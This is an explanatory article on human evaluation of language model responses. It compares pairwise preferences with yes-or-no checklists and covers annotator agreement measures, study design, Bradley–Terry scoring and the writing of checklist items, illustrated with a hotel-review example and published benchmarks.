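# Checklists versus Pairwise Preferences in Human Evaluation of Language Model Responses

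## What the two methods ask of an annotator

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt, and developers rely on people, called annotators, to judge which ones are good. Annotators may be crowd workers, trained raters, or experts such as lawyers. Developers use their judgments to compare and train models.

Evaluators collect human judgments in two main ways. For a pairwise preference, the annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. For a checklist, the annotator reads one response and answers separate questions about it, usually with yes or no. Each question is an item, which many papers call a criterion. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *JudgmentBench* that evaluators rarely justify their choice between the two methods. In their study, practising lawyers used both on the same legal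 tasks.

Pairwise comparison comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone showed how to place specimens on a scale from repeated judgments of which of two was better. His examples included lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting and children's drawings, and his basic procedure didn't allow judges to call two specimens equal. Two handwriting samples lie far apart on the scale if judges nearly always prefer the same one, and share a position if judges split evenly. Education researchers later marked essays this way and called it comparative judgment. Researchers who evaluated computer-generated text also used it, but most had switched to rating each text separately by the time Ethayarajh and Jurafsky published *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train language models, depends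 on pairwise choices. Developers convert many such choices into a reward signal, often with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each response or system one strength score, and then train the language model to earn a higher reward.

Checklists descend from scoring guides for student writing. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had many judges grade the same papers and found that more than half the variability in grades came from random error or the judges' own tastes. Scoring guides were one remedy. A typical guide from the 1970s, quoted in Suskie's (2023) history of the subject, listed between four and a dozen features of writing and described high, middle and low points for each. Evaluators of language models later made a similar move, shifting in the years up to 2023 from single overall verdicts to explicit criteria, which some benchmarks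 have since reduced to yes-or-no propositions (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*).

### One instruction, judged both ways

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, built a benchmark of 500 instructions to test how well models do what a user asks. One instruction calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must open with the word "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary must come at the end. Suppose that two models return these responses:

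| Response A | Response B |
|---|---|
| CUSTOMER 1: The room was good. | CUSTOMER 1: The night porter found my lost passport in ten minutes. |
| CUSTOMER 2: The staff were good. | CUSTOMER 2: I slept better here than I do at home. |
| CUSTOMER 3: The breakfast was good. | CUSTOMER 3: Fresh figs at breakfast won me over. |
| CUSTOMER 4: The pool was good. | CUSTOMER 4: The rooftop pool was warm even in March. |
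| CUSTOMER 5: The location was good. | CUSTOMER 5: I loved being five minutes from the old town. |
| CUSTOMER 6: The room was bad. | CUSTOMER 6: The lift was out of order all week. We were on the sixth floor. |
| CUSTOMER 7: The staff were bad. | CUSTOMER 7: My shower ran cold every morning. |
| CUSTOMER 8: The breakfast was bad. | CUSTOMER 8: Street noise kept us awake until three. |
| CUSTOMER 9: The pool was bad. | CUSTOMER 9: They charged me twice for parking. |
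| CUSTOMER 10: The location was bad. | CUSTOMER 10: The carpet smelled of smoke. |
| Five guests liked the hotel and five did not. They disagreed about the room, staff, breakfast, pool and location. | Guests praised the staff, beds, breakfast, pool and location. Complaints concerned noise, upkeep and billing. Opinion split evenly. |

An annotator who compares the two might well choose Response B because its reviews sound like real guests, while Response A repeats one sentence with the nouns changed. The record of that choice contains only the prompt, the two responses, the annotator's identity and the letter B. Some forms record a little more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want models to use what they remember about a user, offered five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and a space for an optional note.

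Without such a note, a later reader cannot tell whether the annotator preferred Response B for its detail or only for its length, or whether she noticed that it breaks two of the user's instructions. The record also doesn't show absolute quality, since the entry would be B whether both responses were excellent or both were useless.

Now a second annotator takes the checklist that Qin and colleagues wrote for this instruction and answers it once for each response. In shortened form, the eight items and the answers are:

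| Item | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the text include hotel reviews? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Is each review one sentence long? | Yes | No |
| 4. Are five positive and five negative? | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Does each open with "CUSTOMER" and the number? | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Does a summary follow the reviews? | Yes | Yes |
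| 7. Is the summary two sentences long? | Yes | No |
| 8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points? | Yes | Yes |

Response B fails item 3 only because of Customer 6. Qin and colleagues count even a minor deviation as a No, and their example is a single review that is longer than one sentence. Response B also fails item 7 because of the third sentence of its summary.

A developer can see from these sixteen answers where Response B went wrong. The answers also describe each response separately, so annotators can add a third response to the comparison later without rereading the first two. But no item covers whether the reviews are worth reading, so the answers do not record that Response A is monotonous. They also do not record which response the annotator prefers. Response A scores eight and Response B six, but the annotator might still prefer to receive Response B while recognizing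 that it breaks two rules.

Another very common method is the overall rating, which gives a response a single score without separate items. Qin and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, on which 5 meant an entirely accurate and detailed response, 4 a mostly accurate one with slight errors or small omissions, and 3 one that lacked critical details or included inaccuracies. Both hotel responses could reasonably receive a 4, Response A for being thin and Response B for its two slips. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that when two texts get the same score on a coarse scale, the annotator appears indifferent between them even if she clearly prefers one. Annotators also use scales differently. If one keeps to the low end and another to the high end, the average of their scores reflects how strict they are as well as how good the responses are.

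"Rubric" has several meanings in this area. Guidelines from the American testing organisation ETS use it for almost any framework for evaluating responses, including rating scales. A stricter usage in education requires a written description of each level of quality, which excludes yes-or-no checklists. Chen and colleagues distinguish between holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no propositions. In recent work on language models, the word often means a checklist whose items carry points, some of them negative. The legal rubrics in *JudgmentBench*, for example, award points for structure, style and substance, and subtract points for invented or irrelevant material. The hotel checklist would become such a rubric if, say, the even split of opinion earned three points and including the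 name of a real hotel lost two.

### Writing a checklist and answering one

Writing the eight questions takes different skills from answering them. For the harder half of the benchmark, Qin and colleagues had a subject expert write each instruction and its questions. A second expert checked them, and the two revised them until both found each question clear and limited to one requirement. Three specialists in language processing then answered the questions for a trial set of 50 instructions, and later GPT-4 answered them for the whole benchmark. In *JudgmentBench*, too, legal experts wrote the rubrics, other legal experts reviewed them, and practising attorneys applied them to the responses.

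Pairwise preferences do not divide the work as checklists do. Researchers can tell annotators what to weigh or deliberately leave it open. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left it open by asking for an overall preference without presenting more personalisation as desirable. When the criteria are left open, each annotator decides what "better" means while reading.

With a checklist, the author has made most of that decision in advance. Another author starting from the same instruction might have added "Does each review give a specific reason for the guest's opinion?", and Response A would have failed that item. Even if annotators give identical answers to the eight hotel questions, their agreement is not evidence that another author would have chosen the same items.

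The hotel checklist is written for one prompt, so its questions would make no sense for a request to write a sonnet. The benchmark needed 2,250 questions for its 500 instructions, with an average above six per instruction in the harder half. A fixed checklist uses the same items for every prompt, such as "Does the response keep to the format the user asked for?" and "Is it free of factual errors?" One author can write it once, annotators can learn it once, and results from different prompts refer to the same named qualities. But each item is broad. On the hotel instruction, the format question would merge the failures on items 3 and 7 into a single No, and the annotator would first have to work out from the prompt which formats the user had requested.

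### Agreement and validity

Agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same thing. The simplest measure is the raw percentage, which is easy to misread because people who guess also agree some of the time. Two annotators who pick at random between two equally likely labels will match on half of all cases, and with three labels they will match on a third. Researchers therefore use coefficients that subtract the agreement to expect from chance. The best known, kappa, is

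**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two annotators each sort 100 utterances under two labels, which could equally be yes and no. They agree on 70. One annotator uses the first label 30 times and the other uses it 40 times, so by chance they would both use it in 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of cases and both use the second in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, for a total chance agreement of 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, much lower than the raw agreement of 70%. This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha makes a related correction based on disagreement.

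The correction matters most when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a label that fits 95% of cases. Chance alone then produces 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is worse than chance. One label can easily dominate a checklist item. Almost any competent model will include hotel reviews when a user asks for them, so annotators will agree almost perfectly on item 1, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they read carefully.

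*FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, provides a real example. Two native speakers labelled the outputs of several models as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94.0% of the outputs from Qwen3-235B and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1, but kappa was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. These figures imply that chance would produce about 86% agreement on Qwen's outputs and only about 47% on GPT-4.1's, presumably because most of Qwen's outputs received the same label. *FFE-Hallu* attributes the high raw agreement on Qwen's outputs to how easily native speakers spot a fabricated idiom. That may be right, but it has little support, because Qwen also had the lowest kappa of the six models on that task.

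One person can also judge the same pair differently on different occasions, and Thurstone based his law on this observation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". In this small sample, weak preferences were evidently less stable than strong ones.

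A method is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure, which is a separate matter from whether its results are consistent. ETS (2010) illustrates the difference with students' height, which an examiner can measure very consistently without learning how well they write. Validity requires consistency, because if annotators contradict one another, some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. But consistent annotations can still be invalid because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers can share the same prejudice.

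With either method, annotators can agree perfectly without measuring what the study is meant to measure. If every annotator prefers Response B only because it is longer, their agreement is perfect, but the study has measured length. If every annotator gives the same sixteen checklist answers, those answers are good evidence of which model follows instructions, but they favour the wrong response if the purpose is to find out which model writes reviews that a traveller could use. Qin and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, saying that their questions cover what the instruction explicitly asks for and leave out truthfulness and harmlessness.

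Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that an evaluator first define the concept, then check whether the annotation guidelines and scoring rules capture it, and repeat the check whenever the same instrument is used for a new purpose. Many benchmark developers skip this check. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

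Yang and colleagues point out that checklists and preferences are also hard to compare because each method amounts to its own definition of quality, so neither can serve as the standard for grading the other. They therefore generated responses at three intended levels of quality and tested which method recovered that order.

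## How to collect pairwise preferences

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of how to run a pairwise study. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the same question. The researchers used the experts' choices to train a model that writes checklists. Their protocol covers most of the decisions that any pairwise study involves, several of which other researchers have made differently.

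### Choosing prompts and pairs

The mix of prompts affects how much annotators agree. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts from eleven categories because real users' requests cluster in a few kinds of task. Four annotators judged each pair, and one annotator's choice matched the most common choice of the other three in 74.3% of cases for questions about numerical data, but in only 59.5% for open questions such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. A study made up mostly of open questions would look less reliable even with equally careful annotators.

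The two responses should differ enough for a choice to be informative, but not so much that the choice is obvious. Lv and colleagues discarded reports with evident errors or disordered citations and kept the two best for each question. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a collection of legal comparisons, requires the better response to score at least 10% above the other on a rubric and to rank in the top half. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) ranked prompts by how much two models' outputs differed. The top fifth of prompts produced up to 54% fewer ties than random selection. Selecting prompts this way saves work, but the chosen prompts no longer represent ordinary use, so a win rate based on them may exaggerate how often a user would notice a difference.

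You can spot poorly chosen pairs from the votes. If annotators split evenly on most pairs, the responses are probably too close, and if they agree unanimously on almost all of them, the pairs are too easy. To guard against length bias, Lyu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of responses that were longer and shorter than the comparison response.

Comparisons of whole conversations also need to control what the user says to each model. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), each participant talked to two anonymous models at once, and every message went to both. In two separate conversations, participants would have asked different follow-up questions and ended up comparing different exchanges.

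### Hiding the source and mixing the sides

Annotators who know which company's model wrote a response may judge the company instead of the response. Lv and colleagues removed model names and settings, labelled the texts "Report 1" and "Report 2", and randomised which was which for each pair. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, shuffled the order separately for each annotator, which is safer if people tend to favour one side. With that tendency, three annotators who see a pair in the same order lean towards the same response, and the majority vote preserves the error. Separate shuffling lets some of the errors cancel.

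Researchers can check whether annotators favour one side by counting how often they choose the left-hand response. If placement is random and annotators favour neither side, the share should be near half, which in 1,000 independent choices usually means between about 470 and 530. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, using a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better). The average over 40,476 pairs was −0.003. For programming prompts it was −0.128, a slight lean towards the first response, though stronger models may have appeared first more often.

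### Ties and degrees of preference

Lv and colleagues required their experts to choose one report from each pair because, in pilot studies, ties had concentrated on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. Casu and colleagues allowed ties and ran into the same difficulty. Six colleagues judged 120 pairs, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the others. The other five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one chose a tie and the other chose a response. When both chose a response, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. The annotators mostly agreed on which response was better but differed on how large the difference had to be before they would choose one. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, so they don't know how large a difference each annotator required.

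Tie rates vary widely with the question. Lyu and colleagues told annotators to call a tie only when two responses were indistinguishable in quality, and 4.9% of judgments were ties. Petrova and colleagues found a 10% tie rate when participants chose an overall winner, but 65% when the same people compared the same conversations on trust, ethics and safety. The higher rate may be because both models usually behaved well, or because everyday conversations give people little evidence for judging these qualities.

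A tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good. According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), which covers three datasets of user votes, a prompt's difficulty and subjectivity predict ties better than the closeness of the models' ratings. Rating systems predicted outcomes, including ties, 1–3% more accurately when they ignored ties in updating the ratings.

Researchers should state how they count ties, because the method can change the win rate substantially. Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs, choose System X on 45 and System Y on 15, and call the other 40 ties. X wins 75% of the 60 pairs that weren't ties. If each tie counts as half a win, X's win rate is 65%. Forcing annotators to choose would also give about 65% if they picked at random on the 40 close pairs.

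Some studies ask how much better the preferred response is. Wang and colleagues offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, plus a separate option for "neither response is valid", but no tie. The degree of preference carries some information, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their strong preferences more reliably than their slight ones. But different teams may use the scale differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one contractor tended to give firm judgments, while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose "slightly better". The second group's prompts may have been easier, or the contractors may have trained their staff differently. Researchers should compare the distributions of such labels before pooling them.

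### Writing the instructions and checking the work

The wording of the question can change how models rank. Petrova and colleagues asked raters for an overall winner and for winners on four separate qualities. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style. Researchers who want one overall preference should tell raters so and explain what may count towards it.

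Lv and colleagues named four considerations: whether the report answers the question, and how useful, complete, and coherent it is. They set no weights because they wanted to learn how people trade these off. But they also gave a priority order for when the four conflict, with answering the question first. An annotator who follows that order is partly applying the researchers' trade-off instead of her own.

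The experts first noted what the question required, then read each report in full without comparing them, and then reread them side by side. They recorded the main reason for each choice in one to three sentences. If "more detailed" or "better formatted" keeps appearing in these notes, a reviewer can check whether annotators are rewarding padding or bold type.

Before annotation began, Lv and colleagues gave each expert 20 practice pairs and required 80% agreement with answers the researchers had settled on after long discussion. Lyu and colleagues required nine correct answers on ten easy pairs, and hired 16 of 50 candidates. Easy pairs mainly screen out careless people. Harder practice pairs may also select people who share the researchers' taste, which may explain some of the later agreement. Lv and colleagues say they wanted experts to interpret the four considerations in the same way,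 not to share a single correct taste, but a pass mark can't fully distinguish shared interpretation from shared taste.

The researchers continued to check the experts' judgments during the work. One pair in twenty had a known answer, and any expert whose accuracy on these pairs fell below 80% over a window of 50 items stopped for retraining. The researchers also flagged judgments that took under three minutes, since they expected each to take 10 to 15. That threshold would be too high for short responses. In *HREF*, an earlier study with ordinary chatbot prompts, annotators averaged about three minutes per judgment.

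### How many annotators, and how far they agree

With forced choices, three annotators always produce a majority, but it may be only two to one. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which matches (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 because chance agreement is about one half here. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs. On the other 42.2%, the label would have reversed if one expert in the majority had switched.

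Agreement also varied by topic. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. That seems too low, because it measures how often two individuals agree, and a model that learned the majority view could match majority labels more often.

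Comparing agreement between studies requires some care because their designs differ. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), for example, annotators compared two generated user interfaces and could call a tie.

| Study | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 5,651 | 3 | Forced | 71.4% raw; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| Casu and colleagues | 120 | 5, after removing 1 | Tie allowed | Krippendorff's alpha 0.47 |
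| *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* | Not given | 3 | Tie allowed | Fleiss' kappa 0.525 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1,752 | 4 | Tie allowed | 67.0% match with the other three |
| Wang and colleagues | 40,476 | 3 kept from 3–5 | Six degrees | Weighted kappa 0.890 |

The last figure is high partly because Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. Small differences in degree also lower their kappa only slightly. The figure measures agreement in the cleaned dataset and is a poor guide to how often people disagree when they first read two responses.

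The right number of annotators per pair depends on the purpose. Labeling a single pair reliably takes several people, but a comparison of two systems usually gains more from new prompts than from repeated judgments of one pair, which all share that prompt's peculiarities. The choice of annotators also matters. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 participants and found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. A young panel and an older one could therefore each have high internal agreement and still rank different models first.

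### Turning choices into scores

The simplest way to summarize the votes is to take the majority vote for each pair and then compute each system's win rate. Boubdir and colleagues instead averaged the votes and called a tie when the average fell within a set threshold, which keeps a 6–4 split from counting as much as a unanimous vote. But win rates mislead when systems face different opponents. In *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of models as data-science assistants, Claude Opus 5 won 324 of 366 comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 433 of 551, but readers can't compare these rates fairly without knowing which opponents each model faced.

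The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponents into account. It gives each response or system *i* a strength *s*, and the probability that an annotator prefers *i* to *j* is

**P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))**

Rearranged, the difference in strength is the logarithm of the odds:

**sᵢ − sⱼ = ln(P / (1 − P))**

In 66.9% of comparisons, the lawyers recruited by Yang and colleagues preferred the response that was meant to be better. If that were the win rate between two particular responses, their strengths would differ by ln(0.669 / 0.331), or about 0.70. Many leaderboards use the Elo scale from chess, on which this difference is about 122 points.

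With three responses, the model must fit three win rates at once. Suppose annotators make 100 choices for each pair of responses A, B and C, and prefer A to B 67 times, B to C 67 times, and A to C 70 times. A then wins 137 times, B 100 and C 63. Fitting the model means finding strengths at which each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Only differences between strengths matter, so we can set B's to zero. By symmetry, A and C are then equally far from zero, at about 0.53 and −0.53.

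| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 63% |
| B over C | 67% | 63% |
| A over C | 70% | 74% |

The model predicts a wider gap between A and C than annotators showed because it places strengths on a single scale and adds the gap from A to B to the gap from B to C. The difference here is about four points, within sampling error for 100 choices. A larger difference, or a cycle in which annotators clearly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, would suggest that they are weighing different qualities in different pairs, in which case a single score per response would not show why they chose as they did.

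Petrova and colleagues used a version of the formula that handles ties. *DIAL* (2026) notes that another version includes a term for display order, so that raters' preference for one side doesn't distort the strengths.

### Full and sparse designs

In a full round-robin, annotators compare every response with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* responses. Yang and colleagues did this with three responses per task, which takes three comparisons. Six responses would take 15 comparisons, and the 28 models in the study by Petrova and colleagues would take 378.

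Sparse designs leave some of these pairs out. Casu and colleagues arranged six answers to each prompt in a circle and paired each with its two neighbours, which reduced the number of pairs from 15 to six. Lyu and colleagues compared every sampled response with one from a fixed baseline model. This design is easy to extend, but it compares the other models with each other only indirectly, through the baseline. If the errors in two models' measured distances from the baseline are independent and equal in size, the error in the difference between the two models is about 1.4 times as large.

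Petrova and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain. This reduces the number of judgments spent on pairs with predictable outcomes. It also tends to match strong models with each other, which pulls their raw win rates towards 50%, so the researchers reported each model's expected points in a full round-robin.

Any sparse design must link all the responses through a chain of comparisons. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, the data cannot be used to rank A against C. A response that wins every comparison causes a related problem, because its best-fitting strength is infinite. In practice, both problems produce huge or unstable scores with very wide error margins.

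### Whether the best response is good enough

Adding the same number to every strength score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so no particular score marks an acceptable response. An exam must establish whether a candidate meets a standard, and *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, finds that pairwise comparison as now practised is better suited to leaderboards.

Votes from Chatbot Arena show that people can find responses less acceptable while still ranking the models the same way. Visitors to this public website compare responses from two anonymous models and can choose either one, call a tie or mark both as bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes on models whose versions never changed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. For fourteen pairs of models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad"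 votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. The same voters became harsher over time, and the researchers conclude that people's standards had risen.

A ranking doesn't show whether the preferred response is acceptable, so it helps to add a "both are bad" button or ask about acceptability separately. The answers depend on when people give them, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend recording the date of each answer and having annotators judge some unchanged pairs in every period. When they used votes on other models' pairs to correct for the shift over time, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

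## How to write a checklist

A checklist is a written standard, so annotators can decide whether a response is acceptable without comparing it to another. A developer chooses who will write the checklist and whether they will read any responses first. The writers split the prompt into requirements, word each one as a yes-or-no question and decide how much it counts. Someone else then reviews the checklist.

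### Choosing the authors

People with different backgrounds write different items for the same prompt. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2024) compared items from domain experts, lay users and five language models for tasks in nutrition and maths teaching. The experts concentrated on facts and preventing misconceptions. Lay users cared more about presentation and whether they could use the answer, and the models mostly produced low-level checks on the immediate task. If only dietitians write the checklist for a meal plan, an accurate plan that nobody could follow might pass every item.

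Personal experience can matter as much as professional training. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 27 people, who were either blind and low-vision people in the UK or residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They turned what participants said into yes-or-no items for judging AI-generated images of objects such as guide canes and sarees. They also had GPT-4o write lists for the same objects. For a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing braille, GPT-4o's list required a screen for visual feedback. The workshop list ruled out devices with a screen, which blind users can't see. A newer model might not make this mistake, but a developer who knew nothing about notetakers wouldn't catch it if it did.

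Members of a community also disagree with each other. Some participants accepted a guide cane with red reflective tape and others did not, so the researchers left tape off the checklist. That avoids imposing one side's view, but anyone who sees only the scores can't tell that the community was divided.

### Splitting the prompt into items

The easiest requirements to find are the ones the prompt states. Qin and colleagues sort these into five types: content, language, style, format and number. In the hotel prompt, "ten reviews" is a number requirement, the opening "CUSTOMER" is a format requirement, and the summary's key points are content requirements. Neither the prompt nor the checklist mentions style. A checklist writer who works through the five types will notice that gap and can decide whether it matters.

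Users also expect things that they don't spell out. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses, with a human-written checklist for each prompt that includes unstated requirements. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes. In another example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written checklist required the response to ask for the missing rate. A model-written list checked the arithmetic instead, so a response that assumed 3% passed and one that asked the user for the rate failed.

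Unstated requirements are easier to dispute than stated ones, and a checklist writer can always add more of them. Zhang and colleagues allowed only items that the writer could trace back to the prompt. Another reasonable test is whether the user could fairly complain if a response didn't meet the requirement.

The number of items depends mostly on how much a good response has to contain. Zhang and colleagues allowed between two and ten, and most of their checklists have four to six. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, uses exactly 30 for every case. In a pilot, shorter lists missed core content, longer ones spread the evaluation over minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32 items. A fixed length makes totals easier to compare across cases, but it forces a checklist writer who has only 28 good items to add two more.

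These medical checklists also combine items specific to one case with items that many cases share. About 42% of the items appear in only one case, and many of these name particular drugs, doses or test results. The shared items cover matters such as safety and clear communication. This mix is a useful compromise between a fixed checklist and a new one for every prompt.

### Wording the items

Most bad items have one of a few faults. The examples below all use the hotel prompt except the second. It uses a simpler prompt from Qin and colleagues' benchmark, a request for a questionnaire to help guests write reviews.

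| Fault | Faulty item | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two demands in one question | Is each review one sentence long, and does it open with "CUSTOMER"? | Ask about the length and the opening separately. |
| Vague word | Is the questionnaire helpful for hotel guests? | Does every question concern something a guest could describe in a review? |
| Overlapping items | Is the summary two sentences long? Is the summary brief? | Delete the second question. |
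| Item that every response passes | Does the text include hotel reviews? | Delete it if the aim is to compare models. |
| Missing requirement | No item covers whether the reviews say anything specific. | Add: Does each review give a specific reason for the guest's opinion? |

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, has an item that makes two demands. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reproduce it in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, where they test their own company's medical assistant. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The item gives eight points to a response that recommends clotting-factor replacement and provides a specific dose. The assistant recommended the treatment and discussed dosing but gave no figure, so it received no points. Two separate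 items would have given it credit for recommending the treatment. The checklist's author might still prefer a single item if the recommendation is useless to the clinician without a dose.

Vague words are harder to remove, partly because they often come from the prompt. The user asked for a questionnaire to "help" guests, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people will struggle to agree on what counts as helpful. The checklist writer has to decide what would make this questionnaire helpful and write that down.

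Even concrete wording can mislead a reader who didn't help write it. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the researcher who had led the workshops on an object and a coauthor who had not worked with the participants each applied the object's checklist to 50 images. One item required a guide cane to have "sections that are a white color". The coauthor looked for at least two white sections, but the item's author had meant that one was enough. The two researchers agreed on 88% of images for this item. The wording "at least one section" would have prevented the confusion.

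In the study by Johnson and colleagues, an author and a coauthor agreed on only 58% of images for an item that ruled out "heavy embellishment" on a saree. The author remembered that participants had accepted patterns in the woven gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body. The coauthor, who hadn't heard those conversations, allowed no embellishment at all. A better item would be "Is the body of the saree free of added decoration? Ignore patterns woven into the border." Johnson and colleagues also suggest giving annotators a guide with example images and advice on borderline cases. The coauthor worked on the same project, so paid annotators with no connection to it might misread the items more often.

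An image had to pass every item to pass overall. The two readers' final verdicts matched on 64% of the guide cane images and 100% of the Keralan snake boat images. The 100% agreement is less impressive because both readers failed every boat image.

If items overlap, a response can lose several points for one fault. In the hotel checklist, a response with no summary fails items 6, 7 and 8 and loses three of its eight points. The author could delete item 6, which tests only whether there is a summary, but a No on item 7 would then mean either that the summary was missing or that it was the wrong length.

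An item that every response passes can't help anyone choose between responses. Zhang and colleagues describe a checklist about drinking water where both responses met every item. The model judge then preferred one for fitting "healthy hydration practices", which no item mentioned. A human annotator in the same position would probably fall back on personal taste. Still, it makes sense to keep an easy item, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, when a rare failure would be serious.

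A missing requirement is the hardest fault to spot because the answers to the other items don't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of omissions by giving model judges random subsets of the human-written items. Gemini 3 Flash chose the response that people had preferred in 75.4% of pairs with two items per prompt, and in 85.3% with up to eight. Leaving out items can therefore change which response wins.

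### Deciding how much each item counts

The simplest way to score a checklist is to count all items equally, as Zheng and colleagues do. They acknowledge that this ignores that some clinical errors are more serious than others. Points for politeness and good organisation can then offset a dangerous omission.

HealthBench gives each item between −10 and +10 points. In the haemophilia case, a response earns 10 points for telling the clinician within its first two sentences to call for help, 8 for the specific dose, and 7 for fluids to support blood pressure. It loses 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. Together, the two items about calling for help create three levels. A response that gives the advice early gets +10, one that gives it late gets 0, and one that never gives it gets −10. Checklist writers should use such pairs deliberately, since a response that leaves out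 this one instruction scores 20 points lower than one that gives it early.

Numerical weights can also look more precise than the author's judgment is. It would be hard to explain why a dose deserves 8 points and fluids 7. Three or four levels, each with a written definition, would be easier for a second author to apply in the same way. Authors should settle the weights before they see any model's total score, or they may be tempted to adjust them until the expected model wins.

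### Having someone else check it

Reviewers can look for unclear wording, overlap and missing requirements, but some procedures are better at finding one fault than another.

| Checklists | Who writes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, harder half | One subject expert | A second expert, who must agree that each item is clear and makes one demand |
| HealthBench | Physicians | Physicians, whose agreement determines the shared consensus items |
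| Zhang and colleagues | Two annotators, working separately | A senior reviewer, who merges the two lists |
| Zheng and colleagues | One physician | A second physician, followed by a senior audit of about 20% of cases |

The second expert in Qin and colleagues' procedure starts from a finished draft. This helps catch confusing questions, but people who read a plausible list may not think of what it lacks. Separate drafts are better for finding omissions, because an item on only one list shows that the other writer missed it or thought it unimportant. However, the reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' procedure keeps only items on which there is consensus, so an important requirement that only one writer noticed may be lost. Asking both writers about each such item before deciding would be safer.

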